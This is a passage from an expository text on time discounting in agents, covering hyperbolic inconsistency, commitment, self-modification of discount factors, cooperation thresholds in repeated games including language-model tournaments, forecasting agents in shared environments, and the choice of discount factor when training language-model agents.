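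An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step, because the reward of 3/4 there is worth 0.61 at the start, more than any other reward. The agent that counts two steps always plans to stop at the next one, so it waits forever. The undiscounted agent with the growing reservoir, described earlier, also waited forever, but it never planned to stop.

The tool-repair machine can fall into the same pattern if it discounts hyperbolically. Suppose k is 0.2 per step, the tool is worn, and the machine has parts for only one more repair. Today, it values a repair at different times as follows, compared with never repairing:

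| Repair now | In 1 step | In 3 steps | In 5 steps | In 9 steps | In 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.16 |

The best plan is to wait three steps and then make the repair. At the next step the figures are the same, so the best plan is again to wait three steps. The machine therefore never makes the repair, although at every step repairing immediately has a higher value than never repairing.

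Mild inconsistency does less harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that how much the agent's weights change from step to step limits the loss, as judged by its first set of weights. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter therefore can't ruin its behaviour, and neither can a fixed limit on how far ahead it looks, if the limit is long enough. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a limit of 50 steps, the loss is at most about 0.05. Many game-playing programs also search to a fixed depth, and Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

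### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

An agent with inconsistent weights can behave in three ways. A *naive* agent chooses the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will follow. A *committed* agent picks the plan that looks best now and removes its ability to depart from it, like a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning. Strotz described all three behaviours in people, and called the naive person a spendthrift.

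Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the three act differently. At step 1, an agent can take 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, at step 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and then get 3 at step 3. At step 1, its weights for steps 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, its weights for steps 2 and 3 change to 3 and 1.

| Plan | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
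|---|---|---|---|
| Finish immediately | 4 | 8 | |
| Continue, then take the 3 | 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent continues because it expects to follow the plan worth 9. At step 2 it prefers to take the 3, so it ends up with a plan that was worth only 5 at the start. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4, which is worth 8. The committed agent continues, binds itself to wait and gets the plan worth 9. That is 1 more than the sophisticated agent gets, and reward at step 1 has a weight of 2, so a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.5 units of reward at step 1 for a way to commit itself.

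The sophisticated agent's reasoning resembles a game in which each step has its own player, who controls one action and ranks outcomes by that step's weights. The agent looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would want to change its own, given what the others will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but there can be several.

The hyperbolic machine with one repair left has ten equilibria without random choices. In each, it is willing to repair at every tenth step. At such a step it repairs because the next opportunity is ten steps away, and waiting for it is worth 1.16, compared with 1.17 for repairing now. At the steps in between it keeps working, because it prefers to wait for the repair it expects within nine steps. The weights don't determine which steps are the repair steps, so the repair could come immediately or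 up to nine steps later. A committed machine would schedule it for three steps from now. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to choose consistent weights.

The difference between naive and sophisticated agents also matters when inferring preferences from behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman model people choosing where to eat, with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café among the options. A naive diner may set out for the café but give in when he passes a doughnut shop. An observer who assumes the diner is consistent would conclude that he wanted doughnuts all along. A sophisticated diner can avoid the shop by taking another route, but if every route passes one, he may give in even though he foresaw the temptation.

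### Agents that can change their own discounting

An agent that can rewrite its own discount factor has to judge the change by the weights it currently gives future rewards. If those weights are consistent, its later choices will already be the best ones by its present standard, so changing the weights cannot improve them. This agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that, with consistent weights, an agent that chooses afresh at every step does as well as one that follows the best plan from the start.

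A tool-repair machine with γ = 0.9 and a worn tool would lose 2.71 by switching to γ = 0.5, because it would stop repairing. An agent can also have reason not to become more patient. At the fork described earlier, an agent with γ = 0.5 values the right branch at 12.5 and the left at 10. If it raised its γ to 0.99 before reaching the fork, it would go left and lose 2.5 by its present discount weights.

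The argument assumes that the change affects rewards only through the agent's own later choices. If someone gives the machine a reward of 5 for adopting γ = 0.5, it should accept, since it loses only 2.71. The argument also assumes that the agent forecasts and plans without error. An agent with a poor world model may gain by planning with a smaller guidance factor, although it would still want to keep the evaluation factor it uses to judge the results. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) discusses the wider problem that AI systems may depart from their designers' intentions as they evolve, and argues that avoiding inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition helps prevent this.

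An inconsistent agent does have a reason to interfere with its later self. In the money example, at the start, the plan to wait for the 110 is worth 0.99 more than taking the 100. A sophisticated agent that expects to take the 100 would therefore pay up to 0.99 on the first day to prevent that. Strotz notes that a person can make the plan irrevocable or arrange a penalty for breaking it. Any penalty above 8.33 for taking the 100 would be enough, since the 110 is worth 91.67 when the agent makes the later choice.

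Pigeons can learn to bind themselves in this way. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* describes experiments in which a pigeon pecked one of two keys to choose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later. The pigeon could switch later unless it had pecked a third key that disabled switching. Few birds used this key often at first. But a large fraction of those that had often switched to the smaller reward in early rounds eventually learned to peck the third key and wait for the larger one.

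An agent that could rewrite its own weights would not need a penalty. A hyperbolic discounter would want its later selves to keep using today's weights for each date, so that on day 30 it would still multiply the two payments by 1/7 and 1/7.2. After that change its weights would be consistent, and it would have no reason to change them again. It would generally not want to become an exponential discounter, because exponential weights would change how it ranks some plans. A designer who gives hyperbolic weights to an agent that can modify itself should therefore not expect it to keep measuring delays from the present moment.

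### Unknown risks

Hyperbolic weights can be correct when a reward might disappear and the agent doesn't know how likely this is. Peter Sozou showed this in 1998, and Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, restate his derivation. If a reward disappears at a known constant rate λ, the chance that it is still there after time t is e^(-λt), which gives exponential weights. If the agent is unsure of λ, it has to average this chance over all the rates it considers possible. Sozou gave the rates an exponential distribution with mean k, so that high rates are less likely than low ones. The average is then

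∫ (1/k) e^(-λ/k) e^(-λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards.

With k = 0.2 per day, the agent at first expects rewards to be lost at a rate of 0.2 per day. A reward still available after 30 days is probably a safe one, so by then the expected rate is only 0.2/7, or about 0.029. This is why delaying it from day 30 to day 31 reduces its value so little.

Sozou's argument justifies the weights but not the reversal. If both payments are still on offer on day 30, the agent has learned that the risk is probably low. The larger payment now has a 7/7.2 chance of surviving another day, so it is worth 106.9 and the agent should wait as planned. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the general rule. If S(t) is the chance of surviving to time t, an agent that has reached time t should give a reward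 at a later time τ the weight S(τ)/S(t). These weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so the agent is consistent. An agent that takes the 100 has returned to its original estimate of the risk and ignored the evidence from the past 30 days.

Dasgupta and Maskin raise the same objection. They point out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" for two different patterns. In one, a person is more patient when choosing between two distant rewards than between two near ones. In the other, she changes her mind about the same two rewards as they get closer. Sozou's argument explains only the first. Dasgupta and Maskin add that the survivor should become even more resolved to keep to her plan. In the money example, the advantage of waiting does grow from 0.99 to 6.9, but the larger payment is worth 1.07 times the smaller one on both dates.

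An agent may reverse its earlier plan because it is uncertain when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush, worth 1 and due to ripen on day 10, or a blackberry bush, worth 1.5 and due on day 20. Crows may strip the bushes at a rate of 0.1 per day. Each bush may also ripen early, with a chance of 4 percentage points for each day before its due date, or 40% in total for the raspberries and 80% for the blackberries. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 0.56 and the raspberries 0.47, so the bird prefers the blackberries. If neither bush has ripened before day 10, the blackberries have lost much of their chance of ripening early and are worth 0.82, while the raspberries are now due and worth 1, so the bird switches to the raspberries.

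The bird gains by changing its mind, so it has no reason to commit itself in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have given animals an urge to switch because switching usually benefits them in cases like this. In the pigeon experiments, however, the food never came early, so the urge led the birds to choose badly until some learned to block it. Their account fits the results well, but Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a proper test would have to examine the choices a species typically faces in the wild.

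### Teaching agents to discount hyperbolically

Ordinary temporal-difference learning multiplies the value of the next state by the same γ every time, which doesn't work for hyperbolic weights. Fedus and colleagues got around this by using the fact that a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential ones:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ γ^(kt) dγ, for γ from 0 to 1.

With k = 1, for example, the average of γ is 1/2 and the average of γ² is 1/3, which are the hyperbolic weights for one and two steps. The hyperbolic value of a policy is therefore an average of its exponential values. One agent used a single neural network to learn values for many discount factors, then combined them.

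In the first test, the agent chose one of several paths. Path i was i² steps long and gave a reward of i at the end, and in each episode an unknown risk could end the walk early. With a mean risk rate of 0.05 per step, the combined hyperbolic values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for values based on a single γ. An agent using a single γ of 0.975 still chose the best path. When the risks came from a uniform distribution instead, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic values and 0.266 for γ = 0.975, so most of the advantage disappeared. The agent made only one decision per episode, so the test could not reveal any inconsistency.

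Fedus and colleagues then tried the method on 19 Atari games, where it beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14. To find out why, they trained another agent that learned values for many discount factors but used only one to choose its actions. This agent did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come mainly from learning about several horizons at once, which may help the network represent the game, rather than from acting on hyperbolic values.

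Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, criticise the method because its policy ignores how much time has passed. The agent in effect restarts its discounting at every step, so it may not follow the best plan for any fixed objective. Their own agent changes the mixture of exponential values during an episode, multiplying the original weight of each γ by γᵗ after t steps and rescaling the results. If an agent starts with equal weights on γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the corrected weights after five steps are about 3% and 97%. If the discount factors represent possible survival rates, the agent should shift its weights this way after surviving five steps, because an episode with a survival rate of 0.5 would probably have ended by then.

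Moghimi and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 Atari games, using the same hyperbolic weights for both. The corrected agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It still did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that was also given the elapsed time, which suggests that consistency itself helped. In the terms used above, the corrected agent is committed, because it keeps the objective it had at the start of the episode. The comparison measures how much inconsistency hurts performance among hyperbolic discounters, so it gives no reason to prefer hyperbolic weights to exponential ones.

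Long tasks pose a further difficulty because the weights 1/(1 + kt) add up to infinity. A machine that earns at least 1 per step forever has an infinite hyperbolic return whatever it does. Schultheis and colleagues prove that for such reward streams the return is finite only if the designer raises the weights to a power greater than 1. They find the best policy by training a neural network to satisfy a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation in which values depend on time as well as state. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, avoid the Bellman equation by simulating whole trajectories and improving the policy with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition from control theory that an optimal course of action must satisfy at every moment. On test problems with hyperbolic and survival-based discounting, their method was more accurate and stable than existing methods,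 some of which failed to converge.

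## Forecasting and myopic agents in a shared environment

In the cases so far, the gain from a sacrifice has depended only on the agent's own actions and on chance. When several agents share an environment, the gain can also depend on how the others respond, or on the state of a resource they all use.

### The patience that cooperation requires

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R. If both defect, each gets a lower payoff, P. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the highest payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the lowest. The classic values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other agent does, so two agents that maximise their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

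If the game is repeated, an agent can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose one agent retaliates permanently: it cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Against this agent, always cooperating gives a return of R/(1 - γ), while defecting gives T now and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 - γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 - γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 - γ and solving for γ gives

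γ ≥ (T - R)/(T - P).

For the classic payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, because an agent that cooperates gives up 2 in this round and gains 2 in every later one. A stronger temptation requires more patience, so with T = 9 the threshold rises to 0.75.

Cooperation requires the right forecast. An agent that expects the other to defect no matter what it does will defect too, however patient it is. Two agents that both expect this will defect forever, and neither will see any evidence that it was wrong. The right forecast is not enough without patience, and *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) predicts that myopic methods will generally fail to bring language-model agents to this kind of cooperation.

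Two tool-repair machines that share one tool face a similar problem. Suppose the machine that makes a repair still bears the whole cost of 4, but the two split the gain equally. With γ = 0.9, the repairing machine gets back only 2.93, so neither repairs, although a repair would be worth 5.86 to them together. They could agree to take turns, with each refusing forever once the other misses a turn. A machine whose turn it is would then lose 1.07 on its own repair and gain a discounted 0.92 from its partner's repair eleven steps later, so it would still refuse, by a small margin. Taking turns works if γ is at least about 0.905, whereas a machine with its own tool needs only 0.824.

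A constant chance that the game will end after each round acts like a discount factor, so the threshold also applies to agents that don't discount.

The result changes when both agents know which round is last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both agents defect in it. Defecting in the second-to-last round then has no consequences, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged language models by this standard, although nobody had told the models when the game would end. The corrected version points out that cooperation can be rational when the end is unknown. The models' average cooperation rates stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15.

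### Language models in repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to the chance of a game ending. They ran tournaments with the classic payoffs among 24 agents, two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. Before every move, a language model received the payoffs, the match history and the chance of the match ending after each round. After each of five phases, the highest-scoring strategies gained copies and the others lost them.

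The more advanced pair of models cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of ending after each round | Equivalent γ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Only the last condition is below the threshold of 0.5, and Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating in it. Gemini grew from two copies to 16, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase.

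Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the OpenAI model became even more cooperative as the expected length of matches fell. The shorter matches may themselves explain most of this increase, because three quarters of those in the last condition ended after one round, which gave the model few chances to retaliate. When the other agent had just defected on it, the model cooperated 17% of the time, about as rarely as in the long matches (16%). Its mistake was to keep cooperating in the first round even though the match was likely to end soon.

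The models also explained their moves in writing. In one explanation, Gemini wrongly forecast that a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, and it cooperated. The correct average is 1.33 rounds. An average of four rounds corresponds to γ = 0.75, which would have made cooperation reasonable against an agent that retaliates.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that newer ones have since replaced. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used a larger field of 240 classical strategies, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each turn. The language models performed about as well as the best of those strategies.

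In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximise its own points in four games where individual and collective interests conflict. When the games were played for a single round, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. The average payoff was 7%, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates. It rose to 59% when the games were repeated with an 80% chance of another round. When the models met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, it was at most 32%.

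Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population whose users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. The average fell to 2% in single rounds but rose to 99% in repeated games. Pressure to maximise one's own payoff can therefore remove or spread cooperation, depending on whether the agents will meet again.

In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference to the models' cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with the same result, and notes that this chance is the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games. But the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used also give a threshold of 0.5, so cooperation could be sustained at every value they tried. A model that applied the formula perfectly would have had no reason to change its behaviour. Tests on both sides of the threshold,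 such as those of Payne and Alloui-Cros, are better evidence of whether a model takes the future into account.

### A resource that responds to everyone

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, but its actions can still affect the future through a shared resource. Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) modelled such a population in *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments*. Some agents in the model forecast the state of the environment, and others are myopic.

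The state of the environment is a number n, from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best. Each agent follows either a low-impact or a high-impact strategy, as a fishing boat might take a small or a large catch. If z is the share of low-impact agents, the environment changes at the rate

ṅ = 0.3 × (z - n).

The environment therefore always moves towards z. The 0.3 sets how fast it moves compared with how fast agents change strategy.

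An agent's payoff depends on its own strategy, the strategy of the agent it meets and the state of the environment. In the main example the payoffs at the two extremes are as follows:

| | Meets a low-impact agent | Meets a high-impact agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-impact, n = 0 | 5 | 2 |
| High-impact, n = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-impact, n = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High-impact, n = 1 | 2 | 4 |

Between the extremes, the n = 0 payoffs have weight 1 - n and the n = 1 payoffs have weight n. The average payoffs are then

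- low-impact: (1 - n)(2 + 3z)
- high-impact: n(4 - 2z)

Low-impact play yields a higher payoff than high-impact play in a poor environment and a lower payoff in a good one. One of the paper's figure captions reverses this, but the payoffs printed with it match the description here.

Myopic agents compare present payoffs and imitate whoever is doing better, so z changes at the rate z(1 - z) times the low-impact strategy's lead. This produces a cycle. In a poor environment, the low-impact strategy spreads and the environment recovers. The strategy keeps spreading until its lead disappears, so it is most common at that point. The environment continues to improve, the high-impact strategy takes over, and the environment begins to decline after a similar delay.

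### What the forecaster sees

A forecasting agent observes how fast the environment is changing and assumes that the change will continue in a straight line. Its forecast for time t is

n + ṅt.

An agent with discount rate r gives the payoff at time t the weight re^(-rt). The factor r at the front makes the weights add up to 1, so changing r only moves weight between the near and distant future.

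The average delay under these weights is 1/r, and payoffs change in proportion to n. The forecaster therefore values a strategy at

present payoff + (ṅ/r) × (change in payoff per unit of n).

This equals the strategy's payoff in the environment the forecaster expects 1/r units of time from now, where 1/r is the continuous counterpart of the effective horizon.

Suppose n = 0.5, 70% of agents are low-impact and r = 0.15. The environment is improving at a rate of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The average delay is 6.67 units of time, so the forecaster judges both strategies as if n were already 0.5 + 0.06 × 6.67 = 0.9.

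| | Present payoff, n = 0.5 | Forecaster's value, n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-impact | 2.05 | 0.41 |
| High-impact | 1.30 | 2.34 |
| Low-impact minus high-impact | 0.75 | -1.93 |

A myopic agent favours the low-impact strategy, which is currently ahead by 0.75. The forecaster estimates that this strategy is behind by 1.93, so it favours the high-impact one. Like the tool-repair machine, it accepts a loss now because it expects later conditions to make the choice worthwhile.

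Forecasters switch to the more damaging strategy while the environment is still improving, so they aren't motivated by concern for it, but the early switch slows the improvement before it can overshoot. When the environment is declining, they switch to low-impact play early and slow the decline.

The result also depends on r. At this point in the cycle, a forecaster with r above about 0.54 still favours the low-impact strategy, because it gives too little weight to the time when that strategy will be behind.

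### Forecasters among myopic agents

In simulations with these payoffs, a population of myopic agents cycles indefinitely, while a population of forecasters settles at a point where the environment stops changing and both strategies have the same payoff. At this point, n = z = 0.56 and everyone receives a payoff of about 1.62, which is higher than the myopic population's average over a cycle. The forecasters need not look far ahead, because linearising the equations near this point shows that it is stable for any r below about 1.6, which corresponds to an average delay of 0.6 units of time.

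Tilman and colleagues then let the two types compete. Forecasters pay a small constant cost C, which is 0.005 in the example, or about 0.3% of the payoff at the stable point. An agent that considers switching from one type to the other compares present payoffs only, so forecasters get no credit for the gains they expect. Their share of the population grows when

(low-impact share among forecasters - low-impact share among myopic agents) × (low-impact payoff - high-impact payoff)

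is greater than C.

Suppose the low-impact share is 60% among a few forecasters and 70% among everyone else. At n = 0.5, the low-impact strategy earns 0.75 more than the high-impact one, so the forecasters earn 0.075 less than the myopic agents on average, and the cost of forecasting widens the gap to 0.08. If n rises to 0.65 while the shares stay the same, the high-impact strategy earns about 0.26 more, and the forecasters are ahead by 0.02 after subtracting the cost. Forecasters can invade only if their gains from being early exceed their losses while they wait.

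Forecasters did this in many of the simulations, but they never took over completely. As they spread, they make the environment more stable, which reduces the gains from anticipating its changes. If the environment stopped changing, both types would make the same choices, and forecasters would lose C without gaining anything. Myopic agents would then spread again, and the cycles would return. The population instead settles into a mixture of the two types with much smaller cycles. In one example, forecasters made up only about 15% of the population in the long run.

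Both types gain from the calmer environment. In the main example, their payoffs rose to about the level of a population made up entirely of forecasters. Forecasting is therefore a *public good*, because it also benefits those who don't forecast. It can still spread because forecasters also gain privately by changing strategy at better times. A small share of forecasters is poor evidence that forecasting has little value, since the calm that makes it unprofitable may depend on the few who still do it.

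The published version, *The evolution of forecasting for decision-making in dynamic environments* (2023), states the results more cautiously than the 2022 preprint. It says that forecasters "rarely overtake" the population and that forecasting "often" raises average payoffs.

### When an invasion succeeds

Tilman and colleagues introduced small groups of forecasters at different points in the myopic cycle. Some groups established themselves and others died out, depending on their timing, size and mix of strategies. A successful invasion took many environmental cycles. When agents changed type slowly enough, every successful invasion led to the same long-run cycle.

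Forecasters with a lower r were more likely to succeed. With a very high r, they make nearly the same choices as myopic agents, but forecasting still lowers their payoff, so they can't invade. In a 2020 fishery model, Adamson and Hilker found that giving too much weight to the distant future could bring the cycles back. Tilman and colleagues did not find this, probably because their forecasters continually update their predictions and drop a wrong one as soon as the trend reverses.

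Forecasters also start slowly in the model because they use their forecasts only when they meet another forecaster with a different strategy. When they meet a myopic agent, they compare present payoffs. In the main example, one in 70 agents was a forecaster at the start. At that share, present payoffs influence forecasters' strategies about seven times as strongly as forecasts do. This helps explain why forecasters seem to need a critical mass in the simulations.

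Part of this difficulty comes from how the model represents imitation. In an alternative version, forecasters learn strategies only from one another, even when they are rare, and can spread much faster. The long-run behaviour of this version is less orderly. The final cycle depends on when the forecasters arrived, and in one run calm periods alternated with unstable ones.

### What the forecasters leave out

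The straight-line forecast is inaccurate over long periods. In the worked example, the forecast value of n passes 1, the highest value possible, after 8.3 units of time, yet about 29% of the forecaster's weight falls after that point. If the share of low-impact agents stayed at 70%, n would level off at 0.7. A forecaster that knew this would still favour high-impact play, but by only 0.14 instead of 1.93.

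A more accurate forecast of the environment might not produce the same stability, because the exaggerated forecast also makes agents react more strongly to change. Tilman and colleagues did not compare forecasting methods, so their results do not show how the benefit depends on accuracy.

The forecasters in Tilman and colleagues' model predict only the environment. They assume that the share of low-impact agents will stay constant, although the whole cycle comes from changes in that share. Tilman and colleagues expect that forecasting other agents' strategies would have different effects, and leave that question for later work.

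The findings on invasion come from simulations of games in which myopic agents produce cycles. In an environment that stabilizes without forecasters, a costly forecast would have no such advantage. A stable environment also does not guarantee the best outcome for the group, because each agent still ignores how its choice affects the others. In a variant where the payoff of 5 is raised to 8, forecasters settle at a payoff of about 1.83 before costs, while the best fixed mix of strategies would give an average of 2.03.

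### Looking ahead when exploration is costly

Yoshioka (2026), in *Forward-looking evolutionary game dynamics subject to exploration cost*, models a population in which every agent looks ahead. Each agent's action is a number from 0 to 1, which could represent how intensively it harvests a resource. Agents revise their actions from time to time, and searching for a better one uses up a limited budget. They value an action by its discounted future payoff, accounting for the chance that they will change it later. The discount weights have the same form as in the model of Tilman and colleagues.

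In one version of the model, patience has no effect on what agents do. Agents revise their actions about once per unit of time, and they choose at random but favour actions with higher values. If U is an action's present payoff and the discount rate is r, the action's value is

U × r/(r + 1) + a constant that is the same for every action.

The fraction r/(r + 1) is the share of the agent's total weight that falls before its next revision. When r = 1, this share is one half, so the differences between actions look half as large as they do to a myopic agent. But the search budget fixes how far the agents' choices can depart from pure chance. Agents that see smaller differences respond to them more strongly until they have used the same budget, which exactly cancels the effect of the smaller differences. Yoshioka concludes that the discount rate and the search budget play essentially the same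 role in this version.

The discount rate does matter in two other versions, where agents compare their present action with alternatives. Yoshioka applied these versions to a shared resource whose yield per unit of harvesting falls as the average harvest rises. Agents with r = 1 and almost completely myopic agents both ended with an average harvesting intensity of 0.25, at which harvesting slightly more or less brings no gain. The distributions differed, however, with more of the myopic agents harvesting close to nothing. Yoshioka attributes this to a longer perspective, but the paper defines a higher discount rate as giving less weight to the future, so the result instead links near-zero harvesting to a shorter perspective.

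Looking ahead did not reduce the total harvest in Yoshioka's example, whereas it stabilized the environment in the model of Tilman and colleagues. The resource in Yoshioka's example responds immediately to the average harvest, so agents have no delayed change to anticipate. All agents share one discount rate, so the model cannot show whether patient agents would spread among myopic ones. Yoshioka's proof that the model has a unique solution requires a sufficiently high discount rate, so it may not cover very patient populations.

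Yoshioka's agents, like Tilman and colleagues' forecasters, assume that everyone else will keep acting as they do now. Either kind of agent would defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however patient it was, because the only gain from cooperating comes from how the other agent responds.

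## Discount factors in the training of language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes, such as searching the web or running code. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, so they have to decide what counts as a step, when rewards arrive and how much to discount them. The training procedure uses the discount factor γ to set how strongly a reward reinforces earlier actions. The trained model need not use γ when it makes decisions, whereas the tool-repair machine multiplied its forecasts by γ each time it made one.

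### Tokens, turns and a single reward

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the usual reinforcement learning framework, where the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Normally the only reward comes at the end of the episode, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

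Agents that use tools work in *turns*. In each turn, the model writes a response, such as a command, and then reads what the environment returns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a common setup in which the agent has a fixed maximum number of turns and a checking program scores the whole attempt at the end. In this setup, each step is a turn, which may contain hundreds of tokens.

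*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can also treat the whole interaction as one action. This suits GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure -0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same score regardless of its position, which amounts to setting γ = 1.

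### Why γ is almost always 1

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, and that researchers rarely explore other values. One of the main reasons to discount is to keep returns finite, but here every episode has a length limit, so returns are finite without discounting. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, add that later tokens must not count for less, because often only the end of a response determines whether it is correct.

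Li and colleagues prove that setting γ = 1 removes a classical guarantee that a training update will improve the policy. The guarantee applies if the update changes the policy by less than (1 - γ)/(8γ). This limit is about 0.0013 for γ = 0.99 and zero for γ = 1, so without discounting the guarantee covers no change. Practical methods still limit the change but treat the size of the limit as a tuning parameter. A developer could instead start with a lower γ and raise it during training, but Li and colleagues consider this impractical because all-or-nothing rewards make discounted estimates unstable.

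### What a lower γ does to a final reward

A reward of 1 that arrives at step L is worth γ^(L-1) at the first step.

| Discount factor | Steps to success | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 per turn | 10 turns | 0.63 |
| 0.95 per turn | 30 turns | 0.23 |
| 0.999 per token | 1,000 tokens | 0.37 |
| 0.999 per token | 10,000 tokens | 0.00005 |

With γ = 0.95, an agent that succeeds in ten turns 40% of the time has a return of 0.25, which is higher than that of an agent that always succeeds but needs 30 turns.

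The effect of a discount factor γ depends on whether it applies per token or per turn. If a turn contains 500 tokens, a factor of 0.999 per token equals about 0.61 per turn. A factor of 0.99, which was high enough for the tool-repair machine, would reduce the reward for a 500-token answer to less than 1% of its original value if applied per token.

The discount also depends on the number of turns, not on calendar time. A command that runs for a second and one that waits a week for a delivery each count as one turn. With γ = 0.95 per turn, checking on the delivery once a day instead would add six turns and cut the value of the final reward by 26%. A low γ in training is therefore poor evidence that an agent prefers results this week to results next year.

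### Accuracy first, then length

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, by Alex Ayoub and colleagues, examines when a γ below 1 can shorten answers without making them less accurate. Let p be the probability that a policy succeeds, and L the average number of steps in its successful attempts. A success at step t is worth γ^(t-1), which is close to 1 - (1 - γ)(t - 1) when γ is near 1. Averaging over the successful attempts and multiplying by p gives the approximate return

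p × [1 - (1 - γ)(L - 1)].

As γ approaches 1, the part of the return that depends on length shrinks towards zero, so any difference in p eventually outweighs it. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L has the higher return. Ayoub and colleagues use this argument to prove that a Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, maximizes success first and then minimizes length.

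They use a small example to show what happens when γ is too low. Two policies always succeed, in either three or four steps, but one takes the longer route more often. A third policy always finishes in two steps but sometimes fails. Suppose the better of the reliable policies takes three steps 80% of the time, and the quick policy succeeds 90% of the time. The returns are then

- reliable: 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³
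- quick: 0.9γ

The quick policy is best if γ is below about 0.915. Above that value, the faster of the two reliable policies is best, although the two would tie at γ = 1.

The threshold can be much closer to 1 when two policies are almost equally accurate. If one succeeds 90% of the time in 21 steps and another 89% of the time in 11 steps, γ has to exceed 0.9989 for the more accurate policy to have the higher discounted return. The same γ applies to every question in the training set, so it has to exceed the highest threshold among them. Ayoub and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on the threshold, but it is far too close to 1 to guide a designer. In practice they lower γ until accuracy on the training questions starts to fall.

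GRPO can turn a mild discount into strong pressure toward shorter answers. Suppose a group consists of two correct answers and γ is close to 1, so that the shorter answer earns 0.99 and the longer 0.98. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, their scores are +1 and -1, the same as for one correct and one incorrect answer. Ayoub and colleagues warn that if a model changes too fast under discounting, it can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They slow the change by penalizing the model for moving away from a recent copy of itself.

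### Shorter answers to mathematics problems

Ayoub and colleagues trained four language models with GRPO, with and without discounting. They trained and tested the two smaller models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the harder MATH set. They trained the two larger models on part of another collection and tested them on four other sets. The discount applied only to the reward for a correct answer, and only reasoning tokens counted as steps. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

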